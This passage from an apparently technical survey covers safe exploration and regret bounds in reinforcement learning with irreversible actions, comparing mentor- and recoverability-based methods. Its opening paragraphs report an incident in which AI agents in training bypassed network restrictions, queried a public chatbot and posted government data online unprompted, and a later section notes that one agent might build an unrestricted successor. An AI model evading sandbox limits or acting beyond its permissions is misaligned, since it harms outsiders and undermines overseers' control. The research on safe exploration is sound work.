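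OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was reversible for the company but not for the model involved. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how an agent in a training run on 20 September got around its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company recovered slowly, resuming on 1 October after 11 days by the count in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

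OpenAI also said that it would never resume training that model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalized the behaviour. In a regret analysis, a learner finds out that an action is bad by being penalized for it, and then does better, but this model got no chance to improve. Whether its shutdown counts as a loss depends on whether one counts the reward of the models trained in its place. Those models face a more restricted environment, because OpenAI resumed training only after barring internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

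Some of the effects on outsiders, who had no say in any of this, may last. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and press reports do not describe most of that activity. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause with incidents on government websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The harm seems to have been slight, but restarting a training run does not remove what the agents posted. Condon adds that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expects more.

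### Approximate recoverability

Many deployments are recoverable enough for a regret bound to be informative. Engineers can back up databases and keep old versions of programs. A company can release an agent to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI halted access to one model after failures appeared in a limited internal rollout, then rebuilt parts of its monitoring and brought the model back under restrictions. An agent with a narrow task, such as sorting incoming invoices, may have no action available that does lasting damage.

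Suppose that at each step the agent has a probability q of suffering permanent damage, after which it earns no reward, and that it can recover from all other mistakes. Permanent damage then adds at most about q·T²/2 to expected regret over T steps. If q is one in a billion and T is a million, that is 500 units, or 0.0005 per step, and the ordinary bound is nearly right. The approximation holds as long as T is much smaller than 1/q.

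Running many copies of an agent weakens the regret bound if the copies share something that can be lost, such as a company's reputation, because T, the number of time steps, must then include the steps of every copy.

Knowing q is the harder problem. A staged release has the same limits as the test of the fast setting, because a million steps without permanent damage cannot rule out a q that would make such damage likely in the next million. A trial without accidents therefore justifies only a deployment much shorter than the trial.

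Backups give better evidence because engineers can test them directly. They can repeatedly copy a database, delete the copy and time the restoration. This measures the equivalent of ε for stored data without risking the original, but it does not measure how long customers take to forgive a failure.

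## Guarantees that replace recoverability with caution or help

A trial without accidents does not prove that an agent will never do permanent damage. If the environment may contain traps, the agent needs another way to limit its losses. It can take only steps it expects to be able to undo, or learn about dangerous actions from someone else.

### Keeping a way back

In their 2012 paper on safe exploration, Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to remain able to return to where it started. The agent begins with a probability distribution over possible MDPs. It may follow a policy only if its probability of returning afterwards, averaged over that distribution, is at least a chosen threshold. Within this limit, it explores much like an optimistic agent, favouring actions it has rarely tried.

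Suppose the repair agent knows that p = 0.01 and thinks that ε is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1. If it must be able to return with probability at least 95 percent, it can take at most ten fast steps. Ten steps break the machine with probability 9.6 percent, and in half of those cases the damage is permanent. If nothing breaks, the agent can take no more fast steps and has learned nothing about ε.

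The method depends on the initial distribution, since an agent that wrongly believed all breakages repairable would face no limit. It also rules out improvements that the agent cannot reverse. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step has to stay where it is, even if it could cross a one-way bridge to a place where the reward is 1. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that enforcing their condition exactly is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm uses a stricter condition that also excludes some safe policies. Plaut and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that this approach has no regret bound.

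An agent can also estimate from recorded runs which steps are reversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), whose method Plaut and colleagues summarize, use the order in which states occur. If one state always comes before another, the agent infers that it can't return from the later one to the earlier one. In records of fragile machines, W always comes before B, whereas with ε = 0.1 the two alternate. The agent doesn't need a distribution over MDPs, but it needs records that include breakages, and it gets no formal regret guarantee. The inference can also be wrong. If the records cover only commuters' mornings, home always comes before the office, even though everyone goes home in the evening.

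In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes reward subject to an explicit limit on harm. Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024) give algorithms that stay within such limits even though the agent does not know at first which actions cause harm. According to Plaut and colleagues, both results assume that the agent observes the harm it causes, is periodically reset, and knows a strictly safe policy from the start.

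A strictly safe policy stays below the limit, and the agent can use the margin to explore. If the repair machine may break in at most 10 percent of episodes, the "always careful" policy leaves enough margin for ten fast steps per episode. If the limit is zero, no policy can stay below it, so the assumption fails. These results therefore cover harm that a designer will tolerate occasionally.

### Requesting trial runs

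*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, a 2019 paper by Maillard and colleagues, lets the agent specify a policy and receive a record of what happens when someone else, or a simulator, follows it from the current state. Its algorithm has regret of order √T in a large class of multichain MDPs and uses only about log T steps of these trial runs. Increasing T from a million steps to a trillion would therefore only double the number of trial steps.

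The helper needs something to run the trial on, such as a spare machine, but doesn't need to know which actions are safe. The helper could then use the spare to run the 300 fast steps needed to rule out p = 0.01, without risking the agent's own machine.

The regret bound includes a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues note that because of this parameter, both the regret and the number of trial steps grow linearly with T in the worst case. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, so it does not cover infinite state spaces.

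### A mentor who is safe and sometimes right

A mentor can also act in the agent's place. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent hand over any step to a mentor, whom she calls the advisor. The agent then sees which action the mentor took and what followed. The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value;
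- it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with at least some fixed probability, which may be small.

Suppose the agent has either the safe machine (p = 0) or the fragile one (p = 0.01 and ε = 0). The mentor always chooses careful on the fragile machine, but on the safe one it might choose fast 10 percent of the time and careful the other 90 percent. If the agent sees the mentor choose fast, it knows that fast is safe. If it sees careful 29 times in a row, it can rule out the safe machine with 95 percent confidence, since 0.9²⁹ is below 5 percent. The machine still works in either case, whereas an agent that tested the fragile machine on its own would probably break it.

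The two conditions are enough because the mentor's choices show the agent which actions are safe, and the best action eventually appears among them. The agent can then take that action every time and do better than its mentor. On the safe machine, this mentor averages 0.55 per step, while an agent that has learned from it earns 1.

Kosoy's algorithm starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the mentor would behave in it. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks all the hypotheses still on the list. If the mentor would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the step to the mentor.

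The agent also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise one far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate forever. This creates a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis.

The proof bounds the number of delegations by how much information the agent can gain from them. The agent delegates only when it is unsure which actions the mentor would take, so it expects to learn something from each answer. Its uncertainty starts at ln N, and each delegation reduces it by at least a certain amount on average.

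For an effective horizon of h = 1/(1−γ) steps, the regret is of order h^(3/4). With high probability, the number of delegations is of order h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of 32,000, or 0.03 per step, and 32 delegations.

The constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are two actions, the mentor acts optimally 10 percent of the time, and recoverable mistakes lose about 10 units. For two hypotheses, the regret bound becomes informative at a horizon of about 6,000 steps. For a hundred, it takes about 6 × 10¹⁴. (Both figures omit one constant that Kosoy does not specify.)

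A breakage that takes very long to repair does not count as a trap here. Even with ε = 0.000001, a breakage leaves the long-run value unchanged, so a mentor can cause one and still meet both conditions. The regret bound includes the resulting loss through a quantity closely related to the bias span.

A single mistake by the mentor can also ruin the agent. Suppose the mentor accidentally runs the fragile machine fast once and nothing breaks. Under all the agent's hypotheses, the mentor never risks a trap, so the agent concludes that running the machine fast is safe. It then does so and breaks the machine after 100 steps on average.

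### Matching a mentor in any computable environment

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, for any computable environment, including those where no situation repeats. Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn from letting the mentor act for periods of various lengths. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

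Plaut and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee again compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current position, so Mentee would match its mentor perfectly even after breaking the fragile machine.

### Learning from similar states

Plaut and colleagues avoid both the finite list of states and the Bayesian calculations. Their agent applies what the mentor did in one state to similar states.

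In the 2024 paper, the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step safely, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk to vanish as T grows, rather than the average per step, because an average extra risk of 0.001 per step makes catastrophe almost certain over a million steps.

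The similarity assumption is called local generalization. If the agent copies the mentor's action from another state, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's choice for the current state by at most L times the distance between the states, where L is a constant the agent need not know. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance measure must treat the two spots as very different.

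Plaut and colleagues prove that in general, an agent must keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To avoid both outcomes, the agent must not only rely on similarity but also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

Suppose a doctor operates on every spot above some fixed size. An adversary can keep choosing spots between the largest she has left alone and the smallest she has operated on, so the agent may keep guessing wrong. The theorem excludes this by assuming either that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force, or that the cases come from distributions that are not too concentrated. Under the second assumption, the class needs only a finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on its complexity that the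 doctor's rule meets.

The 2025 paper extends the method to multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and each complete their own run, so an agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven has regret at every later step. Plaut and colleagues build their algorithm and its proof in three reductions:

1. An ordinary prediction algorithm learns to guess the mentor's actions. Normally it sees the right answer at every step, but here the agent asks with probability k/T per step and passes on only those answers. If the algorithm would make d mistakes with full information, it now makes about d·T/k, because a mistake goes uncorrected for T/k steps on average.
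2. The agent follows the prediction only if the mentor has already taken the same action in a state within distance r. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does as the mentor does. A wrong prediction therefore adds at most L·r to the risk, and the whole run adds at most about L·r·d·T/k. In n dimensions, the agent needs about r^(−n) additional queries to cover the space.
3. In an MDP, a wrong action may put the agent in a worse state for the rest of the run, which loses at most T units of reward. The regret is therefore at most about T times the total risk from the previous step. The algorithm itself stays the same.

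Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of mistakes is then of order T^(1/(2n+2)), and each adds a risk of order T^(−2/(2n+2)). The total risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), which tends to zero. Multiplying by T gives a regret of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

and the number of queries grows at the same rate. The bound that Ortner and Ryabko proved for recoverable environments has the same exponent. The mentor can thus take the place of recoverability without making regret grow faster with T.

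Both rates worsen quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Ignoring constants, an agent in n dimensions still asks for help at one step in ten after 10^(2n+2) steps, which is 10,000 steps for one dimension, a million for two and 10²² for ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent an initial dataset could reduce the number of queries considerably, since it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

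They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of it takes a lot of computation, and the agent must measure exactly how far each new state is from those it has asked about. In practice, the agent would have to recognise every unfamiliar situation, which no existing method does reliably.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to general computable environments. Their agent combines a rate of learning with an aversion to anything new. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow rewards as low as −M, for a large M. After a long run of normal rewards, the agent believes that trying something unfamiliar could gain it little and lose it a lot.

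A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With M = 1,000, this happens if the agent estimates a 0.2 percent chance of receiving −M forever. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at step t with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that lengthens slowly as t grows. These periods let it learn strategies it would not have tried by itself.

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent's regret against its best mentor as of order T^(2/3+x), for any x above zero. This figure limits the number of steps at which the agent's value is noticeably below the best mentor's from the same position. The underlying theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, which implies only a weaker limit of about T^(5/6) on the sum of the shortfalls themselves.

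The agent becomes independent slowly. With γ = 0.99, the random periods alone leave a mentor in control about 70 percent of the time around step one million, 26 percent around step one billion and 4 percent around step one trillion.

The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If M is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes such an event unless a mentor has caused it before. The required M doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The regret bound grows with M². With M = 1,000, it is uninformative for at least the first 2 × 10²⁰ steps. Guarding against catastrophes that are harder to describe therefore makes the regret guarantee much weaker.

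If all the mentors of a repair machine choose careful, choosing fast is a simple new event, and with a large enough M the agent never tries it. That protects the fragile machine but loses 0.409 per step on the machine with ε = 0.1. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad and is not computable. They also say it might build a successor without this restriction, and that a mentor might be powerless to stop it.

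### Robots that request intervention

In the robot experiments of Xie and colleagues, the helper undoes damage instead of preventing it. The agent learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, and it asks for an intervention if it enters one. The tasks were simulated continuous-control problems in which the agent did not know beforehand which states were irreversible.

Xie and colleagues report that their method needed less experience and fewer interventions than earlier methods. Its main practical benefit is that nobody has to watch the robot continuously for accidents.

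As in *Leave no Trace*, the agent had to enter some irreversible states before it could learn to recognise them. This works if a person can pick up whatever the robot dropped, but not if the robot has broken it for good. The experiments therefore support the idea that agents can learn when to ask for help, but they don't test whether the guarantees hold when damage is permanent.

### What the help costs

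An agent that matches its mentor may still do badly. On the repair machine with ε = 0.1, an agent that copies an always-careful mentor has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure, but it earns 0.409 less per step than the optimal policy. Kosoy's guarantee avoids this problem because it compares the agent with the best policy, but it requires a mentor who sometimes takes the best action.

Plaut and colleagues deliberately allow imperfect mentors, which makes their theorem more general, but the agent is then only about as safe as its mentor. Suppose a mentor on the fragile machine chooses the fast action once in a thousand steps, and so breaks the machine after 100,000 steps on average. An agent that breaks it equally soon has no regret against this mentor.

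The mentor must also answer in time. In the models of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues, the environment does not change while the agent waits for the mentor's answer. A surgical robot can often stop and wait for a doctor, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in the two seconds that a backup driver might need to take over. The driving agent would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation early enough to ask for help before the danger arises.

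The table leaves out constants and logarithms. In the row for delegative reinforcement learning, h is the effective horizon.

| Method | Assumption in place of recoverability | Comparator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-preserving exploration | A good initial distribution over MDPs | None | No regret bound |
| Active roll-outs | Trial runs of any policy from the current state | Best policy | Regret √T with log T trial steps, but linear in the worst case |
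| Delegative reinforcement learning | A mentor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally; finitely many hypotheses | Best policy | Regret h^(3/4), with h^(1/4) delegations |
| Mentee | A mentor who can act for the agent | Mentor, from the agent's position | Matches the mentor in the limit |
| Avoiding catastrophe | A mentor with a learnable policy; similar states call for similar actions | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Extra risk T^(−1/(2n+2)), with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries |
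| Multichain MDPs with infinitely many states | The same | Mentor, from the same starting state | Regret and queries T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Golden Handcuffs | One or more safe mentors; a prior that includes the true environment | Best mentor, from the agent's position | Noticeably worse on at most T^(2/3+x) steps |
| Requested interventions | A helper who can undo the damage | None | No bound; fewer interventions than earlier methods in simulated tasks |
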